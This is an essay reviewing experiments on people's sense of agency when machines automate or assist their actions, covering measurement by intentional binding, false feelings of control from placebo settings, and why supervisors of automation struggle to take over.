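If two people press the button for a lift at almost the same moment, both predict and want the lift to come, so comparing the outcome with what they predicted or wanted doesn't settle which of them called it. Cue integration is the view that the brain combines several kinds of evidence about who caused an event and gives more weight to the more reliable kinds. Signals from the body are usually reliable, but when they are missing or noisy, beliefs about the situation count for more. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment in which people showed less sign of agency over the effects of their own actions when they believed that someone else was causing those effects.

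The feeling of control draws partly on evidence available before an action has any effect. In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian describe a chain from intention to action to effect, and point out that both links matter. The easier it is to select an action, the stronger the feeling of control over what follows. In one experiment they review, people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most options and weakest when they had only one. In another, people who acted under orders felt less agency than people who chose freely, although both performed the same action.

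Delay usually weakens the feeling of control, since an effect that arrives late could have many other causes. Automation can affect several cues to control at once, because the user may choose less, move less, wait longer and know that a machine is involved. This suggests that automation lowers the sense of agency in most cases, though help that makes choosing easier or brings the result closer to the user's goal can raise it.

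### Ratings and judged intervals

The obvious way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt they had. In experiments, participants give a rating after each trial, often from 1 to 7, and researchers put similar questions to drivers of partly automated cars. These ratings measure what Limerick and colleagues call the judgement of agency, an explicit conclusion about who caused what. They distinguish it from the feeling of agency, which people have without reflecting. Someone who knows that the computer did most of the work may give a low rating because that seems the correct answer.

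Intentional binding is supposed to avoid this problem because participants are asked about time, not control. People tend to judge the interval between their own voluntary action and its effect as shorter than an equal interval that begins with an involuntary movement or an outside event. Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported this effect in 2002. Their participants watched a fast clock hand, pressed a key when they liked, heard a tone 250 milliseconds later, and reported where the hand had been at the press or at the tone. Compared with trials in which the press or the tone occurred alone, they placed the press later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, according to Nautilus' *Making good use of bad timing*. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made the finger twitch instead, the perceived times of the twitch and the tone moved apart.

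Many later experimenters drop the clock and ask directly how long the interval was. They can then calculate binding as a difference between two conditions:

binding = judged interval in a comparison condition − judged interval after a voluntary action

Suppose a tone always follows a key press by 500 milliseconds. A participant judges the interval to be 430 milliseconds on average when she presses the key herself, and 470 when a motor pushes her finger down. Binding is the difference between these two averages, 470 − 430 = 40 milliseconds. Her judgements aren't compared with the true interval because people misjudge short intervals for many reasons. If she used a different key and both averages fell by 30 milliseconds, to 400 and 440, binding would still be 40.

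In *The sense of agency in near and far space*, Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026) criticise a claim that people feel more agency over effects close to them than over distant ones. The evidence was that people judged intervals after their own key presses as shorter when the effect was near, but this left out the comparison with passive presses that the definition requires. When they subtracted the intervals after passive presses, the near and far conditions differed by about 11 milliseconds in a computer-based version and about 1 millisecond in a realistic one.

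### Thirteen people and an autopilot

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied both measures to a flight simulation instead of key presses and tones. The thirteen participants came from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and had no particular expertise in flying. Each supervised a simulated aircraft on a flight path until another aircraft, marked by a red circle, appeared in the way. The participant or the automation then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and engage it with a button. A green light and a short sound confirmed the engagement. After 750, 1500 or 2250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the conflict was resolved.

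The four levels of automation divided these steps differently:

| Condition | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Machine | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Full automatic control | Machine | Machine | Machine |

The machine detected the conflict in every condition, so even "full operator control" included some automation. Participants did nine trials at each level, three for each delay. After each trial they estimated the interval between engagement and message, and after each block of nine they rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt that they had caused the avoidance manoeuvre.

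With each step up in automation, judged intervals lengthened and causal ratings fell. Berberian and colleagues interpret the longer intervals as weaker binding and so a weaker sense of agency. The effects were large. Partial eta squared, which is the variation due to an effect as a share of that variation plus the leftover error, was 0.69 for judged intervals (F(3,36) = 26.15) and 0.79 for ratings (F(3,36) = 46.20). Within each person, longer judged intervals tended to accompany lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84.

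That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Berberian and colleagues calculated it separately for each participant from only four points, one per level of automation. Any two measures that change steadily over four levels will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. The number of hand movements per trial also fell as automation rose, so it would have correlated with the ratings too. A better test would be whether, at a single level of automation, binding is stronger on the trials where people feel more agency. Berberian and colleagues couldn't test this because they collected only one rating per block.

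In the fully automatic condition, participants pressed nothing, so they judged the time from the green light and sound to the message, whereas at the other levels they judged it from their own key press. This may explain part of the difference in their judgments. Comparing the other three levels avoids this problem because the same button press started each interval, and the judged intervals still lengthened as the machine took over the earlier steps. An effect of workload is harder to rule out, since someone who has just worked out a heading and dialled it in may have less attention left for timing.

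At 750 milliseconds, automation made no significant difference to the judged intervals. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a time window that depends on the task and is later for complex tasks. This is possible, but it fits poorly with the original clock experiment, where binding appeared at 250 milliseconds. The pattern across delays comes from only thirteen people and three trials per cell, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on it.

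### Does binding measure agency or causation?

The larger worry is that binding may have little to do with intention. Marc Buehner, a psychologist at Cardiff University, argued that people expect causes and effects to be close together in time, whoever or whatever the cause is. In his test, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Causation Warps Our Perception of Time*, participants predicted when a light would flash. In one condition they pressed a button that caused the flash, in another a machine pressed the button, and in a third a signal light came before the flash without causing it. Participants expected the flash earlier after a button press than after the signal light, and whether they or the machine pressed the button made no significant difference.

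Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, found a similar result in virtual reality. Participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw it go down by itself. Binding was as strong when they watched the virtual hand as when they pressed the button themselves. In a follow-up, participants still reported more agency over their own presses, so in this case the ratings showed a difference that binding did not.

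Two later groups tried to settle the matter and reached opposite conclusions. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated the virtual-reality experiment three times with 26 people each time, and in every version participants judged the interval as shortest after their own press. Their data didn't support their initial suspicion that Suzuki and colleagues missed the effect because people's estimates drift towards the average interval. They now think less precise hand tracking may have been responsible.

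*No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 43 people in each. Participants pressed a key, or an experimenter wearing a glove pushed their finger down on it, or an outside event took the place of the press. A cross disappeared from the screen shortly before each of these, so people could predict the experimenter's push about as well as their own press. The effect was a tone in one experiment and a light bulb coming on in the other.

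| Experiment | Own press | Press without intention | No press by a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, tone | 287 ms | 303 ms (experimenter pushes the finger) | 336 ms (another tone) |
| Kong and colleagues, light bulb | 245 ms | 238 ms (experimenter pushes the finger) | 274 ms (unlit bulb appears) |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, intervals in blocks | 271 ms | 335 ms (virtual hand) | 308 ms (button moves alone) |
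| Wiesing and Zimmermann, intervals mixed | 315 ms | 351 ms (virtual hand) | 346 ms (button moves alone) |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, own recorded movements | 378 ms | 410 ms (virtual hand) | 411 ms (button moves alone) |

Kong and colleagues assessed these differences with Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. They counted a value above 3 as substantial evidence for binding and one below 1/3 as substantial evidence against it. When they compared participants' own presses with passive ones, the factor was 0.82 with the tone, which is inconclusive, and 0.15 with the light bulb, which favours no difference. The claim in their title is therefore better supported for the light bulb than for the tone.

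The two sets of results conflict less than the titles suggest. When the virtual hand pressed the button in Wiesing and Zimmermann's experiments, the participant's own hand lay still, so this condition differed from the participant's own press in movement as well as intention. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, the participant's finger moved in both conditions, and the difference between them shrank or disappeared. Feeling one's finger go down may therefore account for much of the effect. However, *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* reports a clear difference between voluntary movements and movements produced by stimulating the muscles. Kong and colleagues' argument implies that such a comparison isolates intention only if people can predict the stimulated movement as well as their own.

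*The developmental profile of temporal binding* summarises the literature as showing that a causal connection is necessary and sufficient for binding, while intention may make it somewhat stronger in adults. Most of these experiments would fit that summary. Results still vary a lot between laboratories. In a virtual-reality experiment reported in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, people gave shorter estimates of the longer intervals after passive actions than after their own, the reverse of intentional binding. The paper concludes that its participants had no implicit sense of agency, but one could just as well conclude that the measure had failed.

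Binding doesn't clearly support the comparator account either. If binding came from predicting the effect of one's movement, it should be stronger when people know which effect to expect. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that knowing the effect in advance made no difference.

Designers who use binding to compare products could easily be misled. Limerick and colleagues report an experiment in which people showed more binding when they tapped their own arm to produce a beep than when they pressed a key. The experimenters interpreted this as a stronger sense of agency. But people who tap their arm feel the touch in both the finger and the arm, and that alone might shorten the interval they judge between the tap and the beep.

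In the autopilot experiment, bodily sensation could explain why the fully automatic condition differed from the rest. It can't easily explain the differences among the three conditions with a button press, and those differences remain the experiment's best evidence that something about choosing and planning affects the judged interval. The ratings showed the same decline, and they don't depend on this dispute.

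### Balloons that inflate themselves

More recent tests of the link between automation and agency have relied on ratings. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, used a task in which students pump up an on-screen balloon. Each pump adds a little money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and then pays nothing. The usual measure of risk-taking is the average number of pumps on balloons that didn't burst.

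In the first experiment, 55 students pumped some balloons by hand and let the computer pump others after the first press. In both conditions, they could stop whenever they liked. They averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer, a medium-sized difference (d = 0.55).

In the second experiment, 43 students also rated how much control they felt over the inflation, from 1 to 7. The computer now did the pumping in every condition, and only the start varied. With no automation, participants pressed any key at any time to begin. With low automation, they chose the moment but the computer specified the key, and with medium automation, it also prompted them to press within two seconds. With high automation, the balloon began to inflate by itself. Average ratings fell as automation increased, from 5.12 with none to 4.58, 4.10 and 3.77 (partial eta squared 0.39).

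In all four conditions, participants could press the space bar to stop the inflation, and only the decision to stop affected how much they earned. The choice of key to start the inflation made no difference to the balloon. Yet the feeling of control fell by half a point when the computer named the key, and by more than a point across the full range of conditions. This is a fairly clear case of the feeling changing while actual control over the result stayed almost the same.

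Chen and Zhang also conclude that automation reduces risk-taking because it reduces the sense of agency. The evidence for this is weaker. Pumps fell from 21.7 at low automation to 21.2 at medium and 20.5 at high, but the condition with no automation, where people felt most in control, didn't differ significantly from any of the others. Participants also gave their ratings after each balloon, when they already knew the result. Someone who has just collected the money from a large balloon may feel in control because of that, so risk-taking may have affected the sense of agency instead.

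The third experiment, with 51 students, kept the start the same and varied a warning that flashed when the balloon had reached between 45% and 55% of its capacity. Before each balloon, participants saw whether the chance of a warning was 20%, 50% or 80%. As that chance increased, ratings of control rose from 3.46 to 3.72 and 3.91, and pumps rose from 32.5 to 34.6 and 37.4. Actual control rose too, because a warning gives information about when the balloon will burst. If it appears at the 20th pump, the balloon will burst somewhere between about the 36th and the 44th. Pumping on to 35 is then a sensible use of the warning, and it seems odd to call it risk-taking. The number of burst balloons didn't change significantly.

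### Music made with AI

Making a piece of music involves many more choices than inflating a balloon. Wenting He (2026), in *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation*, asked 162 students to make a 30-second piece on a cyberpunk theme in 20 minutes. Half had at least six years of formal musical training and half had no more than two. They all used the same music software and AI tools, with different permissions:

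- With low automation, the AI suggested chords or short continuations, and the student developed the melody and structure.
- With medium automation, it generated motifs, rhythms or phrases, which the student modified and combined.
- With high automation, it generated the whole piece from prompts, and the student could make at most one small edit, such as deleting a segment.

Each combination of training and automation had 27 people. Afterwards they answered eight questions about their sense of agency on a scale from 1 to 7.

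| Group | Low automation | Medium automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 4.96 | 4.48 | 3.92 |
| Trained musicians | 5.18 | 4.63 | 3.45 |

Automation had a large effect overall (partial eta squared 0.29). From low to high automation, the musicians' average fell by 1.73 points and the novices' by 1.04. The difference between these declines was modest but statistically significant (p = 0.006). It makes sense that people who could have written the piece themselves would miss writing it more. The students' feeling that the piece was theirs also declined, as did their reported effort. Wenting He proposes that less effort leads to less ownership and so to less agency. But the students answered all the questions together at the end, and the paper acknowledges that the statistics are consistent with this sequence but don't prove it.

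The rule allowing only one edit makes it difficult to tell what lowered the ratings. The students with high automation lost most of their power to change the music, so a lower rating was accurate, whereas participants in the balloon experiment felt less in control while keeping the control that mattered. A group that received a complete piece and could edit it freely would help separate the effect of automatic composition from the effect of the one-edit rule.

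### Agency over the decision

In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026), Gaiqing Kong, who also led the experiments with the tone and the light bulb, distinguishes agency over outcomes ("I made the light turn on"), over bodily movements ("I moved my hand") and over decisions ("I chose this option"). Agency over a decision is the experience of originating and committing to an intention. People can have it without moving, for instance when they decide not to reply to an insult. Kong thinks that this level is left out if the sense of agency is explained only by moving and seeing the effect. By that explanation, a person who delegated everything to a machine should have hardly any sense of agency.

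Suppose someone asks an AI agent to suggest a holiday. It describes three places, she picks one, and it books the flights and hotel. She may feel strongly that she decided where to go, but a measure based on movement can capture little of that feeling because she made no movement that resembles booking a hotel. Similarly, the owner of the thermostat may feel strongly that he decided the temperature because he chose 20 degrees, even if he then does nothing for months.

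Some evidence suggests that making a decision contributes to the feeling of control separately from carrying it out. In Berberian and colleagues' experiment, the two lowest levels of automation differed only in whether the participant or the machine chose the heading. Participants set and engaged the heading by hand at both levels, but their causal ratings were lower when the machine chose it. Kong cites an experiment in which people reported about as much agency over a sound when they believed a thought had triggered it as when they believed a movement had.

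Intentions also seem to bind in time to actions that a machine carries out. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* describes a participant with a brain–machine interface that detected the intention to move and stimulated the muscles to close the hand. When the experimenters switched off the stimulation, so that the intention led straight to a tone, the participant judged the intention to have come about 200 milliseconds earlier than when the hand moved. This result comes from one person, and the doubts about what binding measures apply here too.

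Kong adds the level mainly because generative AI can influence people before they act. Unlike a guidebook, a chatbot can change the options it presents, and its reasons for them, as the user replies. The user then acts freely on the choice, so an experimenter who asks only about control over actions and their results will miss the AI's influence. Kong predicts that strong AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of agency over the decision but leave measures of agency over the outcome unchanged. A test could have people make silent decisions that require no movement, and compare choices they made alone with choices they adopted from an AI.

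The prediction is testable, but a rating of this kind doesn't capture influence that people don't notice. Kong separates the experience of having decided from the capacity to govern one's own decisions, and unnoticed influence may threaten that capacity most. The woman choosing a holiday could give "I decided" the highest possible rating even if the agent had left out the place she would have liked best.

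## When assistance strengthens the feeling of control, and when the feeling is false

In the autopilot, balloon and music experiments, people felt less in control as the machine took over more steps. But help from a machine can make people feel more in control, especially if they keep steering while it corrects their mistakes. The feeling can be false, and some designers have produced it with controls that do nothing.

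### A dot that ignores wrong turns

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square on a screen as quickly as possible. Each tap on the right or left key turned the dot 10 degrees clockwise or counterclockwise, after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the trials, the computer carried out every command. In the other half, once the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the direction of the square, the computer ignored any command that would turn it away. The experimenters did not mention this help and said only that the dot would sometimes respond late or escape the students' control.

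After each trial, the students rated their control over the dot from 1 to 9. At the two longer delays, they reached the square sooner with help and gave higher ratings, although the computer discarded 44% and 50% of their key presses. At the shortest delay, it discarded about a third, and neither speed nor ratings changed significantly. Only one student noticed that the dot often failed to respond when it was heading straight for the square.

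This result is hard to explain with the comparator account. Every discarded key press creates a mismatch between what the student predicted and what she saw, so the ratings should have fallen. Wen and colleagues think the students instead inferred from their success in moving the dot quickly to its destination that they were controlling it. With a long delay, it is hard to tell which key press caused which turn, so success becomes the more reliable evidence.

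Prediction still played some part. With help and a 400-millisecond delay, the students did at least about as well as they did without help at 100 milliseconds, but they felt less in control. Delay therefore seems to weaken the feeling of control even when it doesn't harm performance. In *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) suggest that when a car adjusts its driver's steering, her feeling of control depends on whether the car's movement matches her intention. This keeps a version of the comparator account but moves the comparison to a higher level. It is plausible, but hard to distinguish from the rival account, in which people simply judge whether they reached their goal.

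Success can strengthen the feeling of control even when it depends on luck. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) had people guide a dot past obstacles to a target that changed unpredictably between white and blue. They succeeded only if the target was white when the dot arrived. The steering was almost identical in successes and failures, yet people reported more control over the dot after a success.

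Wen and colleagues estimate that the help reduced the students' actual control by about 42%, but they measured control by counting commands. If control means being able to get the outcome one wants, the students lost very little, because they all wanted the dot in the square. A student who wanted to swing wide of the square couldn't have, but nobody in the experiment had a reason to try, so this loss stayed hidden. Drivers sometimes do have a reason to swing wide, for instance when a dog runs into the road.

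### How much help is too much

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount of help in small steps. People used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar, while the computer reduced their error by a fixed proportion before displaying it:

displayed error = (1 − level of automation) × actual error

If a participant was 60 pixels off centre, the screen showed her about 40 pixels off at 33% automation and 6 pixels off at 90%. At 100%, the cursor stayed on the centre whatever she did with the joystick. As in the dot experiment, no participant knew about the help.

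Across two experiments with 30 people each, people felt more in control at 33% automation than when tracking unaided. Their ratings of control did not differ significantly from unaided tracking at 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, and were lower at 95% and 100%. They rated their own performance well above the unaided level throughout. Ueda and colleagues write that automation boosted the sense of agency until it exceeded 90%. Their data support the weaker claim that 33% automation raised it and that levels from 66% to 90% did not measurably reduce it. They suspect that above 90% the difference between what people's hands were doing and what the screen displayed became too large to ignore.

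Ueda and colleagues' participants felt about as much in control when the screen showed only a tenth of their error as when it showed all of it. In the autopilot experiment, by contrast, ratings of control fell as soon as the machine chose the heading, perhaps because Ueda and colleagues' participants never stopped steering and so could take credit for a good result. They could do this partly because they didn't know about the help, but people don't seem to need to be unaware of help to feel more in control with it. Ueda and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which people felt this way even after the experimenters had told them about the help.

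People may feel control over a result without influencing it at all. In an experiment reported in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), participants pressed a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. In 86% of trials the circle stopped automatically, whatever they did, and participants knew that this would happen in some trials. In half of the automatic trials, the circle flashed white when they pressed the key. The flash did not affect where the circle stopped, but participants felt more control over the stopping when they saw it.

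### Unreliable helpers and announced intentions

These computers always helped in the right direction. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, tested systems that made mistakes. They recruited 40 people and analysed the results of 34. Participants had to work out whether a cloud of dots was heading left or right and press an arrow key to avoid it. In some trials they chose the key, and in others they had to press the key the system had marked. One version of the system was on average worse at the task than the participants, one was about as good, and one was better. In half of the trials, the system displayed a confidence level.

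Vantrepotte and colleagues measured the feeling of control through intentional binding, by having participants estimate the interval between their key press and a sound. They did not ask people how much control they felt, because they worried that someone who had just reported feeling in control might then rate the system as more acceptable.

| System | Average underestimate of the interval | Rated usefulness |
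|---|---|---|
| Worse than the participants | 159 ms | 45 |
| About as good | 146 ms | 55 |
| Better than the participants | 127 ms | 67 |

If a shorter judged interval means a stronger sense of agency, people felt most in control with the worst system and found it least useful. A designer who chose the system with the strongest binding would pick the one people liked least. Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted the binding result, reasoning that an unreliable helper makes people put more effort into the task. The effect of reliability appeared only when the system displayed its confidence, which they think helped people decide how much effort to make.

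But if binding increases with effort, it may not measure control, and another of their results strengthens this doubt. When the system gave no confidence figure, people underestimated the interval by 156 milliseconds if it imposed the choice and by 121 if they chose freely. Taken at face value, this means that people felt more in control when the system chose for them, whereas ratings in other experiments fall when people lose the choice. The usefulness ratings are easier to believe than the binding results.

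An earlier experiment by the same team, *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, used both ratings and intervals. People had a stronger sense of agency, more confidence and better results when the system gave information about its decision. In the 2023 experiment, such information had no significant overall effect on binding, so it is uncertain whether it strengthens the feeling of control. In both experiments, people viewed the more informative system more favourably.

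A system can also announce what it is about to do. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018) tested this in two experiments in which people supervised aircraft. Messages about the system's next action made people more willing to accept the system and improved their performance. Vantrepotte and colleagues report that the sense of agency also rose.

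An announcement adds to actual control if it gives the operator useful information while she can still object. If she can't intervene, it only makes the action easier to predict, but that alone can produce a false feeling of control. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Wegner and others in which people stood still in front of a mirror while a helper behind them reached forward and moved the helper's own hands where the participants' hands would have been. When participants heard an instruction describing each movement beforehand, they reported some control over the helper's hands. An operator who reads "turning left in five seconds" and then watches the aircraft turn left is in a rather similar position.

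### Lottery tickets

In the best-known example of a false feeling of control, reported by the psychologist Ellen Langer in 1975, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it than people who had been given one. Langer concluded that choosing a ticket made people feel more likely to win, although every ticket had the same chance, and she called this an illusion of control.

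In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people may have kept their tickets for reasons other than believing them luckier. The tickets carried football players, letters or symbols, so people may have picked one they liked. They may also have expected to feel more regret if they gave up a ticket they had chosen and it won.

Klusowski and colleagues expected the illusion to be robust, and ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In the first seven, people either chose lottery numbers or colours or received them at random. Choosers did not feel more likely to win or bet more. A later experiment checked that the bets were sensitive enough to reveal a difference. When every number had a 35% chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet an average of $0.18 of their $0.50. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so that choosing well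 helped, choosers bet $0.25 and the others $0.20.

The effect finally appeared when they asked people to estimate the probability that their own box contained a prize. With three identical boxes, choosers estimated 35.6% on average and non-choosers 32.1%. But most people gave the correct answer, and a minority could produce this difference even if choosing caused no illusion. Suppose one person in ten believes from the start that the middle box has a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, while everyone else says 33.3% for each box.

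- If they choose, the believers all take the middle box, and the average estimate is 0.9 × 33.3 + 0.1 × 50 = 35%.
- If they receive a box at random, only a third of the believers get the middle one. Their estimates average 33.3%, and so does the whole group's.

To separate the two explanations, Klusowski and colleagues looked at the box that each person considered most likely to win, whether or not it was their own. If choosing caused an illusion, choosers should have rated this favourite more highly than non-choosers did, but they didn't. The researchers ran two more experiments, in which they also asked some participants for estimates before those participants had a box. They concluded that choice reveals mistaken beliefs people already hold rather than creating them.

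This is strong evidence against the illusion that Langer described, but it doesn't show that false feelings of control are rare. Klusowski and colleagues asked people how likely they felt they were to win, not whether they felt they had caused something. The lottery experiments therefore give no reason to doubt that the people who saw the circle flash felt more control over its stopping, although their key press had no effect on it.

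### Settings and buttons that do nothing

In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues tested controls for a social media feed. One was a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts were but put them in random order. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the setting was random.

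A larger experiment found a much smaller benefit. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, gave 762 Americans a minute to browse a Twitter feed with a working popularity slider, a fake one, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no setting. In the 2018 experiment, the fake slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. This time, the largest difference between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points. Follow-up experiments that copied more of the original method, with 123 Twitter users in the final analysis, found no large effect either.

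One possible reason is that the fake slider in the first experiment had some use. Participants saw only ten posts at a time, and moving the slider brought up new ones. Hsu and colleagues' participants could reach more posts just by scrolling, so the slider was less useful to them. People who moved the fake slider did feel slightly more in control, with the estimated probability of a high rating rising from 8% to 12%. Those who clicked the swap button were no more satisfied, which suggests that a control pleases people only if they expect something useful from it.

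Stories about fake buttons in buildings and streets are popular but weaker evidence. CNN's *Illusion of control* reports that the world is full of buttons that do nothing, and quotes Langer as saying that they have a psychological effect. 99% Invisible's *User Illusion* describes a New Yorker who presses a crossing button, a lift's "close door" button and an office thermostat, and says it is "quite possible" that none of them did anything. An individual can't easily find out, because lift doors close and traffic lights change eventually whether or not anyone presses a button, and a crossing button might work only at certain hours. Testing one would mean timing the lights repeatedly with and without a press, or asking the engineer who wired it. Even proof that a button does nothing would not show that pressing it made anyone feel better.

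The evidence about misleading software settings is better. Hsu and colleagues describe a Facebook setting that let people restrict their data to "Friends Only" while Facebook continued to share it with outside apps that their friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. The setting gave less protection than its label implied, though it was not a pure placebo, since it may well have hidden data from strangers on the site.

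### Small adjustments and unused overrides

A control can also be real but very limited. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people forecast students' test scores and paid them for accuracy. Participants could rely on a statistical model that they knew was imperfect, or on their own judgement. They were much more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and it made little difference whether they could change each forecast by ten percentile points or only two. Participants who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts, because they stayed closer to it.

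Simmons also worked on the lottery experiments, and the two sets of results are compatible because choosing between identical tickets changes nothing, whereas moving a forecast by two points changes the forecast. But people were indifferent to the size of the adjustment, so a company could win their acceptance with a very small concession. That should worry anyone who takes acceptance as a sign that users have enough control.

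People may value an override even if they never use it. Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022), in *EMMI*, write that users trust automation more if they can overrule it, even if they never do. They cite a 2016 paper by Schaefer and Straub on driverless vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. Trusting a system is not the same as feeling in control of it. Oetermann and colleagues also warn that drivers who take over suddenly can endanger themselves, and propose letting passengers guide the car indirectly instead.

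Hsu and colleagues tested the idea more directly, because only about 30% of the people with a slider used it. If the mere availability of a control matters, the other 70% should have felt more in control than people without a slider. They didn't in the main experiment but probably did in the follow-ups, though they were no more satisfied with their feeds. Hsu and colleagues suggest that non-users may have taken "I felt in control" to mean that they could have changed the feed, while users took it to mean that they had. There is therefore little evidence that people value controls they don't use. A minute on Twitter is also not a good test, because people have much less reason to care about a feed slider than about the brake in a self-driving car.

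### The case for and against faking it

Some researchers think the feeling of control is worth preserving even if it is partly false. In *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation* (2020), Nakashima and Kumada call it important to study how to maintain this feeling "(illusorily)" under automatic control, since most such systems still need some manual control. Wen, Kuroki and Asama argue that the feeling matters for safety, because a driver who no longer feels that she controls a partly automated car may stop paying attention and rely too much on the automation.

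The safety argument assumes that a driver who feels in control will be ready to act. Wen, Kuroki and Asama themselves cite a study in which drivers responded to reminders to hold the wheel and watch the road, but still failed to stop the car from hitting an obstacle. If the feeling comes largely from good results, it will be strong while the automation is working well, which is when the driver gets the least practice at correcting it. The dot and cursor experiments did not test how people coped when the help failed partway through a trial.

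Comfort is the other main argument for false controls. Hsu and colleagues discuss "benevolent deception", in which a system deceives people in a way they would endorse. Players might not mind a power-up that does nothing if it makes a game more fun. A more serious example is a woman with an eating disorder who keeps asking a video site for more dieting videos. To protect her health, the site could ignore her requests, assuming she would approve if she knew. Attitudes to placebos offer some support for this reasoning. In a 2013 survey, 76% of people said a placebo treatment was acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help. But 21% thought placebos were never acceptable, and the American Medical Association forbids doctors to give them without the patient's informed consent.

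Hsu and colleagues conclude that fake settings on social media are rarely ethical. People use feeds for many purposes, so a designer can seldom be sure that a particular deception serves them all. Someone who uses a popularity slider to find out what other people are reading, for example, will be misinformed. False or exaggerated control can also lead people to take risks. In research the paper cites, people who had more detailed control over their personal information shared more of it. Hsu and colleagues also found that fake sliders barely raise satisfaction, so a company that used them would risk its users' trust for almost no gain.

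A person who thinks she controls a system is likely to blame herself when it goes wrong, as Vaccaro and colleagues' participants did. The consequences are worse at work, where she may have to answer for the failures of automation she supervises. Limerick and colleagues advise particular care over the sense of agency in such systems. If she has only the feeling of control, she may accept blame for something she could not have prevented. People can also make the opposite mistake. According to Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, people who see an AI system as an agent tend to shift responsibility onto it, and feel less agency themselves even when they have as much control as before.

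Chatbots may encourage false confidence even without fake buttons. Wang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Perceived control and immersion in AI chatbot interaction*, surveyed 338 users and distinguished feeling in control of the conversation, such as its pace and topics, from feeling in control of what the chatbot produced. People who felt more in control of the conversation also tended to feel more in control of the output. They may have been right, since good follow-up questions often improve the answers. But a survey of feelings can't show whether the answers did improve, and someone might steer a conversation skilfully and still receive answers that leave out what she most needed to know.

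Designers can often strengthen people's feeling of control without deceiving them. The flash in Nakashima and Kumada's experiment did so even though people knew that the circle usually stopped by itself. A flash that means only "the system has registered your key press" deceives nobody. Designers can also give people back a decision. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) replaced autoplay in TikTok's video feed with a button that people had to press to start each video. This significantly increased their perceived agency and reduced their tendency to lose track of time. However, they preferred a different change, which divided the feed into pages and had a less clear effect on their sense of agency.

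## Why people who supervise automation lose the ability to take over

Designers of automated plants and aircraft usually keep an operator in charge in case something goes wrong. She can switch to manual control at any time, so she formally has as much authority as before. But when she has to take over, she may lack the information, time and skill she had when she did the job herself.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how this happens, and deals mainly with process industries such as chemicals and power generation. Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, yet they leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These include noticing that the automation has gone wrong and taking over, which Bainbridge thinks only someone already controlling the process could do.

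### What a quiet year does to an operator

Suppose an operator has run a chemical reactor by hand for ten years when her company automates it. The controller works well, and for a year she has almost nothing to do but watch.

The operator soon stops watching closely. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators write readings in a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

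A person who supervises automation also loses track of what the plant is doing. An operator in manual control remembers conclusions rather than raw readings, for instance that the pressure will peak in ten minutes and she should leave a certain valve alone until then. These conclusions take time to form, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

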